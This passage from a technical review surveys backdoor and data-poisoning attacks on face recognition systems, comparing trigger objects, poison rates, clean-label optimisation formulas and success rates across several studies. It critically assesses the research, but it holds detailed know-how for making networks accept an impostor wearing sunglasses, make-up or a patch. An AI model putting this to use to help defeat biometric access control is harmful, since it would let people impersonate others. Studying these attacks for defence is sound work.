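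Some of that resilience may have another cause. Pasquini and Böhme found that a backdoored network tended to classify a face as the target whenever it could not identify the face reliably. If these networks did the same, they might classify a badly blurred face as the target whether or not the person wore a trigger.

Degrading images in software this way also leaves out changes in angle, distance and shadow, so the result does not contradict the failures that Xue and colleagues saw in their complex scene. A network can recognize sunglasses in a fuzzy picture and still miss them from the side. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, describes real objects as highly effective triggers in many conditions, but sensitive to placement, viewpoint and imaging quality.

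In one test, described in their supplementary material, Wenger and colleagues changed both the camera and the setting. They used an iPhone 11 to film some of the same volunteers wearing the bandana in a place that does not appear in the training photographs. Software extracted still images of the faces and passed them to the network, which classified them as the target 95% of the time. This is good evidence that the backdoor did not depend on one phone or a familiar background. However, the test covered only the bandana, and the network had been trained to recognise the wearers.

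### An attacker who controls ten identities out of 75

Few attackers could add photographs of everybody in a dataset. A more plausible attacker is a dishonest crowdworker paid to collect or label a small part of the data. To simulate this, Wenger and colleagues combined the photographs of their ten volunteers with PubFig, a collection of photographs of 65 public figures. The attacker controlled only the volunteers' photographs and poisoned a quarter of them. The target was a randomly chosen public figure, so the attacker did not need to photograph the target.

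For each object, the team trained five VGG16 networks, each with a different target. Clean accuracy stayed between 96% and 100%. The attack still succeeded 100% of the time with sunglasses, 99% with the filled-in tattoo, 98% with the bandana and 97% with the outline tattoo. Its success rate fell to 85% with dot stickers, varying widely between targets, and to 68% with white tape. Both objects had reached at least 98% on VGG16 when the attacker could poison every identity.

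The overall poison rate was lower here because all the original PubFig pictures were clean, and the network had to distinguish 75 people instead of ten. The experiment does not separate these two changes, so either could explain why the tape and the dots became less reliable. It does show that an attacker with an effective trigger object can succeed without altering most of the dataset. The people wearing the triggers were again the ten volunteers whose photographs the attacker had supplied.

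The team also ran a few tests with up to 500 identities from FaceScrub, another collection of photographs. They retrained the last five layers of VGG16 instead of the last two, and sunglasses and bandanas still worked as triggers more than 95% of the time. Having more identities does not seem to protect a closed-set system against these two objects.

### Why earrings fail

The tattoos worked well even though they are also small, so Wenger and colleagues ruled out size as the reason the earrings worked less well. They considered two other explanations, the object's appearance and its position.

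They began with class activation maps, which are heat maps showing the parts of a picture that contributed most to a network's answer. In a network with an earring backdoor, the highlighted areas lay on the face in both clean photographs and photographs with earrings. This result alone is inconclusive, because a network that has failed to learn a trigger will show little response to it. But the team saw the same focus on the face in other networks, including clean ones, which suggests that it comes from learning to recognise faces.

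The training method may have strengthened this effect. The team changed only the last two layers of each network, so the earlier layers kept the features they had learned from large face datasets. Jewellery at the edge of the picture is little help in telling people apart, so those layers may have passed on little information about it. A network trained from scratch on the poisoned data might learn an earring as a trigger more easily, but the team did not test this.

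The team got more direct evidence by moving a pasted earring around the image. The attack succeeded less often as the earring moved outwards. Position is the best explanation, because the object and the editing method stayed the same throughout, and the team trained three networks with different targets for each position.

The team then compared three objects on and off the face. They moved the earring to the middle of the face with software, and moved the sunglasses and the bandana down to the neck. They trained new networks for each arrangement. The results for the two other networks come from the supplementary material, and clean accuracy is again in brackets:

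| Object and network | On the face | Off the face |
|---|---|---|
| Earrings, VGG16 | 99% (100%) | 69% (91%) |
| Earrings, ResNet50 | 98% (85%) | 58% (88%) |
| Earrings, DenseNet | 100% (93%) | 86% (63%) |
| Bandana, VGG16 | 98% (100%) | 72% (93%) |
| Bandana, ResNet50 | 99% (100%) | 88% (66%) |
| Bandana, DenseNet | 98% (94%) | 95% (64%) |
| Sunglasses, VGG16 | 99% (100%) | 81% (90%) |
| Sunglasses, ResNet50 | 100% (100%) | 73% (78%) |
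| Sunglasses, DenseNet | 95% (98%) | 100% (82%) |

On VGG16, the sunglasses, bandana and earring each worked as triggers at least 98% of the time on the face, and between 69% and 81% of the time off it. Part of the earring's drop may come from the editing, since the earring on the face was pasted in and the one on the ear was real. This is a minor concern, because the sunglasses and bandana also worked less often off the face.

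On DenseNet, the bandana's success rate fell only three points when it was moved to the neck, and the sunglasses worked better there than over the eyes. The team says that the other networks led to similar conclusions, but the DenseNet success rates do not support the claim that triggers fail off the face.

On DenseNet, clean accuracy fell to between 63% and 82%. The team's explanation is that when the network cannot easily detect the trigger, it associates the target with facial features that happen to appear in the poisoned photographs. Clean photographs contain some of those features too, so the network labels some of them as the target. The team found that most of the misidentified clean faces were labeled as the target, which fits this explanation.

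A high success rate can therefore be misleading. When earrings were the trigger, DenseNet classified 85% of the triggered photographs as the target, but it also misidentified 37% of the clean ones. It would probably have classified some of that 85% as the target even without the earrings. The attack fails as a backdoor because the network makes so many mistakes that its owner would be unlikely to deploy it.

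The object's exact position on the face seems to matter less. In the simple scene that Xue and colleagues tested, a black square worked almost as well on the chin as on the forehead. Attackers are limited in practice because the object must be on the face, where most accessories are easy to see. In a complete system, software that crops tightly around the face may also cut earrings and scarves out of the picture before recognition begins.

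### Other people's hats and glasses

Wenger and colleagues also measured how often people wearing similar accessories would set off a backdoor by accident. They photographed their volunteers in 26 common accessories, including hats, headbands, scarves and masks, and tested the photos on networks with bandana and sunglasses backdoors.

More than half of the 26 accessories activated the bandana backdoor more than 50% of the time, and headbands and hats were among those that activated it most often. The network had apparently learned something closer to "fabric on the head" than to one specific bandana. In an office, people wearing hats in cold weather might trigger such a backdoor by accident and reveal it.

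Other objects set off the sunglasses backdoor much less often. The 26 accessories activated it 20% of the time on average, and 14 of 15 other pairs of sunglasses never did. This was because three of the ten volunteers wore glasses in their clean photographs, from which the network had learned that glasses alone do not indicate the target. When the team trained new networks on only the remaining seven volunteers, all 15 pairs activated the backdoor every time, and the average for the other accessories rose above 50%.

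This helps explain why Chen, Liu and colleagues found that other glasses never set off their backdoor. The 1,283 people in their data, which came from online videos, presumably included many who wore glasses. A varied training set can help the attacker by teaching the network to respond only to the exact pair used as the trigger.

An attacker can also supply that variety deliberately. The team photographed their volunteers in five other bandanas, labeled the pictures with the correct names and added them to the training data. Accidental activations fell sharply but did not disappear. This approach also requires the attacker to take more photographs and slip more files into the dataset.

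### Later tests on other people and cameras

Nobody appears to have repeated the whole study with new volunteers and several cameras. The closest later test, by Xue and colleagues, used different photographs and ten times as many identities. Its average results in simple scenes agree well with the earlier ones, but success varied by target. In the simple scene, the square on the forehead succeeded between 75% and 100% of the time, depending on whom the attacker was trying to match. In the complex scene, no object succeeded more than 35% of the time for any target unless training included the distortions.

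*Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* uses a face dataset with 100 identities, only ten of which appear with the seven trigger objects. The paper also suggests that results should vary more with real objects than with pasted ones, because a network can memorise a pasted pattern but has to learn what different views of a real object have in common.

All these experiments used closed-set recognition. Pang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Learning on Siamese Networks Using Physical Triggers*, attacked FaceNet, an embedding network, and report a success rate of 99% with a loss of only 0.001% in clean accuracy. But their attack requires far more control than adding photographs to a dataset. As well as poisoning the data, they retrained the network's last linear layer for two separate tasks, producing correct embeddings for clean faces and reacting to poisoned ones,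 and then combined the two outputs. Voth and colleagues found that attacks designed for closed-set systems perform poorly in open-set face recognition.

There are few replications, probably because the photographs are hard to collect. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) note that the original study needed more than 3,000 pictures of people's faces and that collecting such data raises privacy concerns. They instead search public image collections for objects that already appear together. If many pictures show a desk with a pencil on it, for example, a researcher can relabel those pictures to make the pencil a trigger without photographing anything. They applied this method to everyday objects, not faces. Using it for face recognition would require many pictures of different named people wearing the same accessory.

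## Can the poisoned photographs or the trigger go unnoticed by people?

Anyone who looks through the target's pictures after a dirty-label attack should quickly find the poisoned ones, because they show several different people under one name, all wearing the same sunglasses. Chen, Liu and colleagues blended the glasses in faintly, but this doesn't hide the fact that the faces belong to other people.

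Some researchers have since tried to hide the poisoning by altering photographs of the target so slightly that a person would see nothing wrong with the face or the name attached to it. Others have replaced the sunglasses with a trigger that belongs on a face, such as a smile or make-up.

### Altering the target's own photographs

The simplest way to avoid labelling photographs with the wrong name is to add photographs of the target wearing the trigger. Dao, Le and colleagues (2024) tried this with sunglasses in *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, and it never worked for four of five pairs of people. A likely reason is that the network can learn to identify the target from the rest of the face, without relying on the sunglasses.

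The team's alternative starts from ordinary photographs of the target without the trigger. The attacker uses software to make small changes to the pixels and leaves each photograph labelled with the correct name. A network trained on these photographs should then mistake one chosen impostor, wearing real sunglasses, for the target. In the team's example, an employee wants the system to accept him as the chief executive. The attacker needs photographs of the employee in the sunglasses to calculate the changes, but never adds those photographs to the training data.

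Finding the right changes means solving one problem inside another. In the notation used earlier, with small adjustments:

$$\min_{|\delta|\le\varepsilon}\;\sum_{x\in S}\ell\big(\theta(\delta),x,y_t\big)\quad\text{where}\quad\theta(\delta)=\arg\min_\theta\sum_{(x,y)\in D_\delta}\ell(\theta,x,y)$$

In the right-hand part, the victim trains a network as normal on $D_\delta$, the dataset that includes the altered pictures, and obtains the parameters $\theta(\delta)$. In the left-hand part, the attacker wants the trained network to give the target's name, $y_t$, to the photographs in $S$, which show the impostor in sunglasses. The limit $\varepsilon$ caps the change $\delta$ to each pixel. With a limit of 16, a colour value of 100, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, must stay between 84 and 116.

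Solving this exactly would mean training a whole network again after every small change, so the team tested three shortcuts. The most successful, gradient matching, minimises

$$1-\cos\big(g_{\text{poison}},\,g_{\text{attack}}\big)$$

Here $g_{\text{attack}}$ is the direction in which the network's parameters would move if it trained on photographs of the impostor in sunglasses labelled with the target's name, and $g_{\text{poison}}$ is the direction they move when it trains on the altered but correctly labelled pictures of the target. When the two directions agree, the expression is zero, and the harmless-looking pictures change the network in the same way as the mislabelled ones would. Feature matching is simpler and alters the target's pictures until the network's internal representation of them resembles its representation of the impostor in sunglasses. The third shortcut, MetaPoison,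 simulates two steps of training and adjusts the pictures according to the result.

To find out what the changes contained, the team removed every photograph of the impostor from the training data and put the impostor's name on the target's altered pictures. A new network trained on this data recognised 75% of the impostor's real photographs and gave the impostor's name to none of 200 strangers' faces. The altered pictures had evidently taken on features of the impostor's face, which helps to explain why this kind of backdoor works mainly for one person. The limit on the changes in this experiment was 32, twice the highest limit in the main tests. When the team amplified the changes, the outline of the sunglasses also appeared.

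### Results with real objects

For these tests, the team photographed ten volunteers, nine men and one woman, all Asian. The 21,238 photographs consist of 3,344 clean ones, 9,790 with one of seven objects, and 8,104 for measuring accidental activations. The volunteers posed indoors and outdoors, at different angles and distances, and in different weather. The network was a ResNet50 already trained on a large public collection of faces, and the attacker knew its design.

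The next table gives attack success rates with real sunglasses for five randomly chosen pairs of impostor and target. The attacker altered or added 10% of the target's pictures (roughly 30).

| Pair | Target photographed in sunglasses | Feature matching, limit 16 | Gradient matching, limit 8 | Gradient matching, limit 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81.5% | 86.9% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.4% |
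| C | 0.0% | 12.8% | 48.9% | 98.6% |
| D | 0.0% | 22.9% | 21.8% | 98.3% |
| E | 0.0% | 30.4% | 51.4% | 97.8% |

Gradient matching with the higher limit worked for everybody. Halving the limit made the attack unreliable, and MetaPoison's success rate did not exceed 15% for any pair. Clean accuracy stayed above 99%.

Pair A was unusual because the network identified the impostor in sunglasses as the target 26% of the time even without poisoned photographs. The team suspects that the network had learned a weak backdoor from clean photographs because the target's everyday glasses resembled the sunglasses. Removing the target's pictures that most resembled the trigger sharply reduced the attack's success. An attacker who can choose among several targets could look for such a resemblance.

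The other objects all had the lower limit of 8, and their results depended heavily on who wore them. Pair F is a sixth combination of volunteers.

| Object | Pair E, gradient matching | Pair E, feature matching | Pair F, gradient matching | Pair F, feature matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake beard | 97.8% | 90.3% | 71.1% | 28.5% |
| Face mask | 58.5% | 20.1% | 93.7% | 86.6% |
| Hat | 19.7% | 0.0% | 62.8% | 21.5% |
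| Sunglasses | 25.3% | 5.8% | 46.6% | 0.3% |
| Sticker | 65.1% | 14.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Earrings | 1.6% | 0.0% | 10.8% | 0.0% |
| Headband | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 0.3% |

Earrings failed here, as they had for Wenger and colleagues. The sticker worked 65% of the time for one pair and never for the other, so an attacker can't simply pick the best object from a list. Dao and colleagues think an object works well when it hides the features the network uses to recognize the impostor, or when it resembles something in the target's own pictures. Chance also affects the results at this limit. Sunglasses scored 25.3% for pair E here and 51.4% in the previous table, with the same reported settings.

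The later version of the study, *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*, adds 90 public figures to the ten volunteers. The attacker alters 30 pictures for the sunglasses and 26 for the fake beard, less than 0.3% of the training data. The study also compares the attack with dirty-label poisoning under the same conditions, both when the victim trains only the network's last layer and when they train the whole network.

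| Poison | Sunglasses, last layer | Sunglasses, all layers | Fake beard, last layer | Fake beard, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target wearing the object, correct name | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Object pasted onto the impostor, wrong name | 72.7% | 17.3% | 85.7% | 59.5% |
| Impostor wearing the real object, wrong name | 99.3% | 99.5% | 99.7% | 100.0% |
| Gradient matching, correct name | 95.2% | 99.1% | 99.3% | 100.0% |
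| Feature matching, correct name | 98.2% | 99.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

On faces, then, hiding the poison barely weakened the attack. Feature matching worked much better than in the earlier version, probably because the team now calculated the changes on three networks at once and retrained those networks during the process. In the second row, real sunglasses succeeded 17.3% of the time with only 30 pasted pictures and a network whose layers were all trained. This qualifies the finding of Wenger and colleagues that pasted and real sunglasses work about equally well.

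The near-perfect scores warrant some caution because the team tested one pair of people per object, although results had varied widely between pairs in the earlier version. The team also calculated the changes from half of the impostor's photographs with the object, then measured success on all of them, including the half used to design the attack.

Whether the poison works also depends on the victim's type of network. In a test on pictures of animals, with a real tennis ball as the trigger, poison made for one type of network worked 81.5% of the time on that type and at most 0.4% of the time on three others. Poison calculated on all four types together worked between 37% and 94% of the time, depending on the type. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's network therefore has to include the right type in the mixture.

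The implantation counts as digital because nobody in the altered pictures wears the trigger. Photographs of the impostor guide the changes. The activation tests used photographs of people wearing the real objects.

### What an inspector would see

Labeling the poisoned photographs with the correct names removes the most obvious clue, but people may still see the changes to the pixels. Dao and colleagues report that their standard method leaves fine-grained noise that people can clearly see. The problem is worse on faces because skin is smooth and the noise also falls on areas where it doesn't help the attack.

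Their remedy replaces the hard limit with two penalties, one for changes above the limit and one for sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. For pair F in sunglasses, this raised the success rate from 51.9% to 97.8% at a limit of 8. The altered pictures were also closer to the originals. A standard measure of image fidelity rose from 29.8 to 36.9 decibels, which means the squared pixel error fell to about a fifth.

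A smaller pixel error is only indirect evidence that an inspector would miss the poison. The later paper calls the poison "highly stealthy against human inspection" but reports no test in which people looked for it. In the comparison with dirty-label poisoning, the paper's near-perfect results on faces come from the hard limit, which it describes as noticeable on faces. The single result for pair F is therefore the best evidence that an attack on faces can be both smooth and successful.

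An inspector would need to look at the right pictures at full size, with no originals to compare them with. Slight graininess in 30 photographs is much easier to miss than 30 strangers in sunglasses, and an inspector who noticed it might blame compression.

### Other wearers and similar objects

Accidental activations can also expose a backdoor, so Dao and colleagues designed theirs to activate for only one impostor. They then measured how well activation was limited to that person.

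When other volunteers wore the trigger, the network mistook them for the target 12.5% of the time with the fake beard and 13.9% with the sunglasses. The team reduced these figures to 3.9% and 2.5% by adding a term to the attacker's objective that favours identifying other wearers correctly, and the impostor's success rate barely changed. But the attacker then needs photographs of the other people wearing the object, which brings back much of the work that made the attack by Wenger and colleagues hard to carry out.

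The extra term did not make lookalike objects less likely to set off a backdoor. Objects resembling the fake beard set off the beard backdoor on the impostor's face about half the time, with or without the term. Objects resembling the sunglasses set off the sunglasses backdoor less than 1% of the time. These accidents are less serious for the attacker than accidents with other people, since they only happen to the impostor.

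### An attacker who supplies one person's photographs

To calculate these changes, an attacker needs access to the training data and the ability to alter other people's pictures. When a company asks each employee to send in photographs, the employees have less access than that. In *Wicked Oddities*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) study an attacker who supplies pictures of the target only and knows nothing about the other people or the network. The attacker could be the target, such as an employee with access to a building who poisons his own pictures so that anybody with the trigger is recognized as him.

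This attacker puts a trigger on some of the pictures and leaves the names correct. As the failed sunglasses test showed, a network can ignore a trigger on a face it recognises easily. The team therefore poisons the pictures that look least like the rest, on the theory that the network will lean on the trigger when the face itself is hard to learn. To find them, the attacker runs every picture through a freely available network and scores it by

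$$s(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(1-\cos(z,z_i)\big)$$

where $z$ is the network's description of the picture and $z_1$ to $z_k$ are the descriptions of the $k$ most similar pictures of the same person. The main experiments used $k=50$. A high score means that even the nearest pictures are quite different, and the attacker poisons the pictures with the highest scores.

The main tests used small pictures of objects and traffic signs, but a supplementary test used photographs of 50 public figures from PubFig. The target person had 322 training pictures, and the trigger was a pattern of faint stripes across the whole image.

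| Pictures to poison | 20% of the target's pictures (about 64) | 50% of the target's pictures (161) |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 13.20% | 29.31% |
| Chosen by the score above | 24.92% | 62.09% |

Choosing the pictures carefully roughly doubled the success rate, but the attack still failed more than a third of the time after the attacker had marked half of the target's pictures. An inspector might well notice stripes on that many photographs of one person. The pictures with the highest scores are also the unusual ones, so someone cleaning the dataset may delete them for other reasons.

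An earlier attack, *Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2023), improves the trigger instead of the choice of pictures to poison. It also needs only the target's pictures and unrelated public images, and it poisons less than 0.5% of the target's pictures. Nguyen and colleagues combined the two ideas on a standard set of small pictures of objects. With 25 poisoned pictures, the optimised trigger worked 56% of the time when those pictures were chosen at random, 90% when they were the hardest and 13% when they were the easiest.

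The tests by Nguyen and colleagues were entirely digital, including the trigger at the moment of attack. *Narcissus* reports that its trigger also works in the physical world, but Dao and colleagues object that it describes that experiment in too little detail to judge. They add that the trigger is a conspicuous, printed-looking pattern, so a person using it at a door would be easy to notice even if the training pictures were not.

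### Smiles, raised eyebrows and ageing filters

Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos (2020) point out in *FaceHack* that officials at automated border gates have travellers remove hats and glasses but typically give no instructions about facial expressions. In two separate experiments, *FaceHack* used changes to the face itself as triggers, which can't be taken off like sunglasses.

The first applied four filters from FaceApp, a popular phone application that edits portraits, to photographs of ten celebrities and labelled the edited pictures with the target's name. Each backdoor was for one impostor. At a poison rate of 15%, the attack succeeded 94.73% of the time with the young-age filter, 89.47% with the smile filter, 85% with the old-age filter and 68.42% with the make-up filter. Clean accuracy was between 90% and 94%. Software made every change in both training and testing, so this attack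 suits a website that accepts uploaded profile pictures. The results don't show that a person could set off the backdoor in front of a camera.

The second experiment used real expressions. CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs, already has labels for smiling, arched eyebrows, narrowed eyes and a slightly open mouth. The attacker trained the network on expressionless faces labeled with their correct names and on faces with the chosen expression labeled with the target's name. Anyone making that expression should then match the target.

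| Expression | Success at a poison rate of 33% | Success at a poison rate of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Smile | 70% | 90% |
| Slightly open mouth | 30% | 80% |
| Arched eyebrows | 40% | 70% |
| Narrowed eyes | 70% | 60% |

Each expression was tested on ten photographs, so 90% means nine pictures. The photographs were of ten different people, one of whom was presumably the target. Even a clean network should name that person correctly. The poison rates are also very high, because the collection has at most 35 pictures of each person.

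People made these expressions in front of a camera, so in that sense both the poison and the trigger were physical. But the photographs already existed, and nobody smiled at a recognition system in order to be mistaken for someone else. A deliberate smile at a border gate may differ from one photographed at a film premiere. The team also did not test whether a real smile can activate a backdoor planted with the smile filter, and left that question to future work.

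Smiling also has a drawback as a trigger: everybody does it, so people can set off the backdoor by accident. The reported clean accuracy of 94% was measured on pictures without the trigger, so it does not include these accidental matches. The backdoor would be less likely to be noticed at a border gate where most travellers keep a straight face.

Sarkar and colleagues used software instead of observers to judge whether people would notice the filters. They reduced each picture to a 64-bit summary, called an image hash, and counted how many bits the filter changed. By one measure, the filtered pictures were between 93.75% and 96.87% similar to the originals, or two to four bits apart. A second measure, which records differences between neighbouring pixels, gave the same score, 92.18%, to the old-age filter and to a picture with purple sunglasses pasted on, which any inspector would notice.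 Such scores are designed to find duplicate images and are weak evidence of what people notice.

### Make-up applied by software

Make-up is a more practical disguise than a permanent smile because many people wear it and can choose a particular style. *MakeupAttack* (Sun, Jing and colleagues, 2024) uses it as the trigger in a dirty-label attack. The software copies make-up from a reference picture onto a face and is designed to preserve the person's identity.

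The attack begins by training this make-up generator on 2,719 pictures of people with make-up and 1,115 without. The attacker applies it to 10% of the recognition network's training pictures and gives them the target's name. After the network has trained for a while, the attacker uses its current state to improve the generator, adding a penalty of the form

$$1-\cos\big(M(x_g),\,M(G(s,r)+\psi)\big)$$

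where $M$ is the recognition network's feature extractor, $x_g$ is a genuine picture of the target, $G(s,r)$ is face $s$ with the make-up from reference $r$, and $\psi$ is random noise. The penalty is small when the network's description of the made-up face resembles its description of the target. The improved generator then produces new poisoned pictures, and training continues with those. For each training picture, the software picks the reference image that best suits the face, so the poison contains several styles. In the attack itself it always uses the most common one.

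Averaged over three types of network, the attack succeeded 96.03% of the time on 62 people from PubFig and 99.83% of the time on 270 people from VGGFace2. The networks' accuracy on clean photographs hardly changed. For comparison, Sun and colleagues tested the striped pattern from the previous attack, which succeeded on average only 11% of the time on PubFig.

Sun and colleagues describe an attacker who can only query the network and poison its data, but their full procedure also requires the attacker to replace the poisoned pictures during training. This replacement adds little. Without it, the success rates were 95.41% and 99.67%, although clean accuracy on PubFig was about four points lower.

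Each poisoned photograph may look natural on its own, but it is still labelled with the wrong name. If 62 people are equally represented and the poison rate is 10%, about six poisoned photographs carry the target's name for every genuine one. With 270 people, the ratio is 27 to one. An inspector who opened the target's photographs would see mostly other people, even if their make-up looked natural.

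In the reported attacks, the generator added all the make-up digitally, to both the training and test faces, and the network received the results as image files. A person could copy the general style of the reference picture with a brush, but the generator had also learned to make changes that bring a face closer to the target in the network's internal representation. Those changes might not work when painted on by hand, in different light and with different cosmetics.

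## Do backdoors work in systems that match people they were not trained on?

Backdoors can work in these open-set systems, but they have to change where the embeddings of triggered faces lie, because the systems have no target name to output.

### From a target name to a target region

While a matching network trains, its classification layer holds one direction for each person in the data, and the network learns to turn a person's photographs into embeddings that point in that person's direction. ArcFace, the common training objective mentioned earlier, gives the correct person the probability

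$$p=\frac{e^{s\cos(\phi_y+m)}}{e^{s\cos(\phi_y+m)}+\sum_{j\neq y}e^{s\cos\phi_j}}$$

Here $\phi_j$ is the angle between the embedding and the direction for person $j$, $y$ is the correct person, $s$ is a scaling factor and $m$ is the margin. Training pushes $p$ towards 1.

The margin is meant to make the training task harder. Suppose an embedding lies 40 degrees from the correct direction and 60 degrees from the nearest wrong one. The cosines are 0.77 and 0.50, so an ordinary classifier would already pick the right person. With a 30-degree margin, ArcFace adds 30 degrees to the first angle, which lowers its cosine to 0.34. The correct person now scores lower than the wrong one, so training keeps pulling the embedding towards the correct direction. This leaves wide gaps between the embeddings of different people, including people the network has never processed.

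Suppose an attacker adds a trigger to photographs of many different people and labels them all as one target. Training pulls the embeddings of these photographs towards the target's direction, whatever face is behind the trigger. When the developers remove the classification layer, they also remove the target's label, but the rest of the network still maps triggered faces to the same region.

Two strangers who both wear the trigger can therefore match each other. With the threshold of 0.35 that Chen, Shen and colleagues used, two embeddings match if they are less than about 70 degrees apart. If the trigger brings every face's embedding to within 34 degrees of one direction, any two are at most 68 degrees apart, so they all match.

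This lets the attacker in only if one of the stored embeddings also lies in that region. In an all-to-one attack, an insider puts one there by enrolling while wearing the trigger, and anyone who wears the trigger later matches the insider. The person whose name the attacker used in the training data need not be enrolled. If that person is enrolled, a stranger wearing the trigger might match them without an insider's help, because training pushed the embeddings of their ordinary photographs in the same direction.

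### Conventional attacks on matching networks

Voth and colleagues tested whether backdoors built for closed-set systems still work when a system matches people it was not trained on. They trained backdoored classifiers on 5 to 100 people, then used the networks to compare faces from two photo collections, LFW and WebFace. They tested four recognition systems (FaceNet, ArcFace, MagFace and QMagFace) with triggers that included sunglasses, a hat and a red square.

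The team measured the false non-match rate separately on clean and triggered faces. For triggered faces, this rate is how often the system fails to match the face to the target. An attacker wants both rates to be low.

The next table compares digital and physical sunglasses on WebFace, for networks trained on 100 people, at a false match rate of 1%. Some FaceNet results at stricter settings are clearly misprints. They repeat the ArcFace results, and in places the error rises when the threshold becomes more lenient, which is impossible. The results at 1% do not have this problem.

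| System | Digital sunglasses: clean error | Digital sunglasses: triggered error | Physical sunglasses: clean error | Physical sunglasses: triggered error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 57.1% | 49.4% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| ArcFace | 39.1% | 5.3% | 32.7% | 22.9% |
| MagFace | 65.3% | 76.8% | 34.5% | 46.6% |
| QMagFace | 73.5% | 72.5% | 37.0% | 54.0% |

These systems are too inaccurate to deploy. At a false match rate of 1%, meaning that one stranger in a hundred is accepted, even the best one rejects about a third of genuine matches. At a false match rate of 0.1%, ArcFace with the physical sunglasses rejects 51.2% of genuine matches and misses 53.5% of triggered ones.

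The physical sunglasses gave lower triggered errors than the digital ones on MagFace and QMagFace, about the same error on FaceNet and a higher one on ArcFace, so they were not consistently harder to learn. But LFW and WebFace are collections of existing photographs, so presumably nobody put on sunglasses for these tests and tried to pass as the target. The comparison covers two versions of a trigger in image files and is weak evidence about what would happen if someone wore the sunglasses in front of a real face recognition camera.

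Voth and colleagues are right that the networks perform poorly on clean faces, but their conclusion that the backdoors also perform poorly is too sweeping. With digital sunglasses, ArcFace linked about 95% of triggered faces to the target but failed to match 39% of genuine pairs, so it had learned the backdoor better than it had learned to recognise people. By contrast, MagFace hardly responded to the red square. Its scores separated triggered faces that should match from those that should not about as well as guessing would.

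On WebFace with digital sunglasses, ArcFace's clean error fell from 88.5% with five people in the training data to 39.1% with 100. Training a network to tell five people apart does little to teach it the features that distinguish everybody else, so some of the failure may come from the small training sets and not from the poison.

### A training objective with two parts

Voth and colleagues changed the training objective to build a backdoor that suits a matching system. Their Feature Stabilized Trigger Loss has two parts. One penalises the network when it stops behaving normally on faces without the trigger, and the other when it fails to produce the malicious behaviour on faces with the trigger. The loss also appears in a bachelor's thesis by one of the team, *Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (Dane, 2023).

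In conventional attacks, a classifier can correctly name everyone in a small training set and still produce embeddings that are useless for comparing strangers. The new method addresses this weakness with an objective that acts on embeddings, which can keep ordinary faces well separated while grouping the triggered ones together. Dane found the method highly effective.

However, the attacker has to control how the network trains, as in the attack on FaceNet by Pang and colleagues.

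### Poisoning five networks without touching the training

Le Roux and colleagues found that an attacker can plant all-to-one backdoors without controlling the training process. They did so in five types of matching network by poisoning only the data, and trained the networks with standard margin-based objectives.

The team first trained clean networks on MS1MV2, a public collection of face photographs with thousands of identities, then trained them further on a poisoned version of it. In the dirty-label attack, 5% of the photographs contained the trigger and were labelled with the target's name. One trigger was a patch of random colours, 15 pixels square, in the bottom right corner of the 112-pixel image. Another was a pattern of faint stripes across the whole face. Software added both triggers to the training and test images.

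The tests used pairs of photographs from seven standard collections. Each pair showed two different people, both with the trigger, and the attack succeeded if the network matched them as the same person. With dirty labels, it succeeded 100% of the time for both triggers, on all five networks and all seven collections.

Clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker added the trigger only to photographs of the target, was much less reliable. The stated poison rate of 30% presumably refers to the target's own photographs, because no single person could account for 30% of such a large dataset. The next table gives the lowest and highest success rates across the seven collections. Its last two columns show how often each network rejected genuine pairs at a false match rate of 0.01%, before and after the dirty-label attack with the patch.

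| Network | Clean-label patch | Clean-label stripes | Genuine pairs rejected, no backdoor | Genuine pairs rejected, dirty-label patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GhostFaceNetV2 | 0.5–7.3% | 9.4–33.9% | 30.7% | 26.3% |
| IRSE50 | 1.6–13.7% | 36.4–59.6% | 8.2% | 7.3% |
| MobileFaceNet | 0.1–3.5% | 24.9–61.9% | 15.3% | 20.1% |
| ResNet50 | 0.1–2.5% | 6.0–22.8% | 10.6% | 11.0% |
| RobFaceNet | 0.3–6.0% | 44.1–83.8% | 24.2% | 25.8% |

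The clean-label patch failed almost completely, probably because the network can recognise the target's face without using the trigger, which is also why the correctly labelled sunglasses failed in Dao and colleagues' experiment. IRSE50's slightly higher figures for the patch mean little because that network also failed to learn normal recognition. The stripes did better, perhaps because they cover the face and make it harder for the network to recognise the target without using them.

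One clean-label attack reached 100% success on MobileFaceNet, using a large mask pattern from Chen, Shen and colleagues' enrolment attack as its trigger. Even a network with no backdoor treats different faces as more alike when they carry such a pattern, so the result may be due more to the pattern than to the poisoned photographs.

Le Roux and colleagues conclude that the backdoors do not affect performance on ordinary faces, which is fair for most of the networks. However, MobileFaceNet rejected 20.1% of genuine pairs with the backdoor and 15.3% without it. GhostFaceNetV2 did better with the backdoor, possibly because the backdoored networks had trained for longer. Some of the IRSE50 results contradict one another. The same backdoored network has an accuracy of 64.4% on LFW and a near-perfect score on a closely related measure, so some rows were probably swapped.

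### How few poisoned photographs are enough

At a poison rate of 5%, the attacker would have to supply 50,000 photographs for every million in the dataset. Le Roux and colleagues therefore lowered the rate in steps, using MobileFaceNet and the dirty-label patch.

The network did not train on the whole dataset at once. It processed 1,024 photographs at a time, called a batch, and adjusted its parameters after each one. The average number of poisoned photographs in a batch is the poison rate $\beta$ times 1,024. If the photographs arrive in random order, the chance that a batch contains at least one is

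$$1-(1-\beta)^{1024}$$

The third and fourth columns of the next table come from these two calculations.

| Poison rate | Poisoned photographs per million | Average per batch | Batches with at least one | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50,000 | 51.2 | nearly 100% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 10.2 | nearly 100% | 100% |
| 0.005 | 5,000 | 5.1 | 99% | 99.9–100% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1.0 | 64% | 96.1–99.3% |
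| 0.0005 | 500 | 0.5 | 40% | 99.5–100% |
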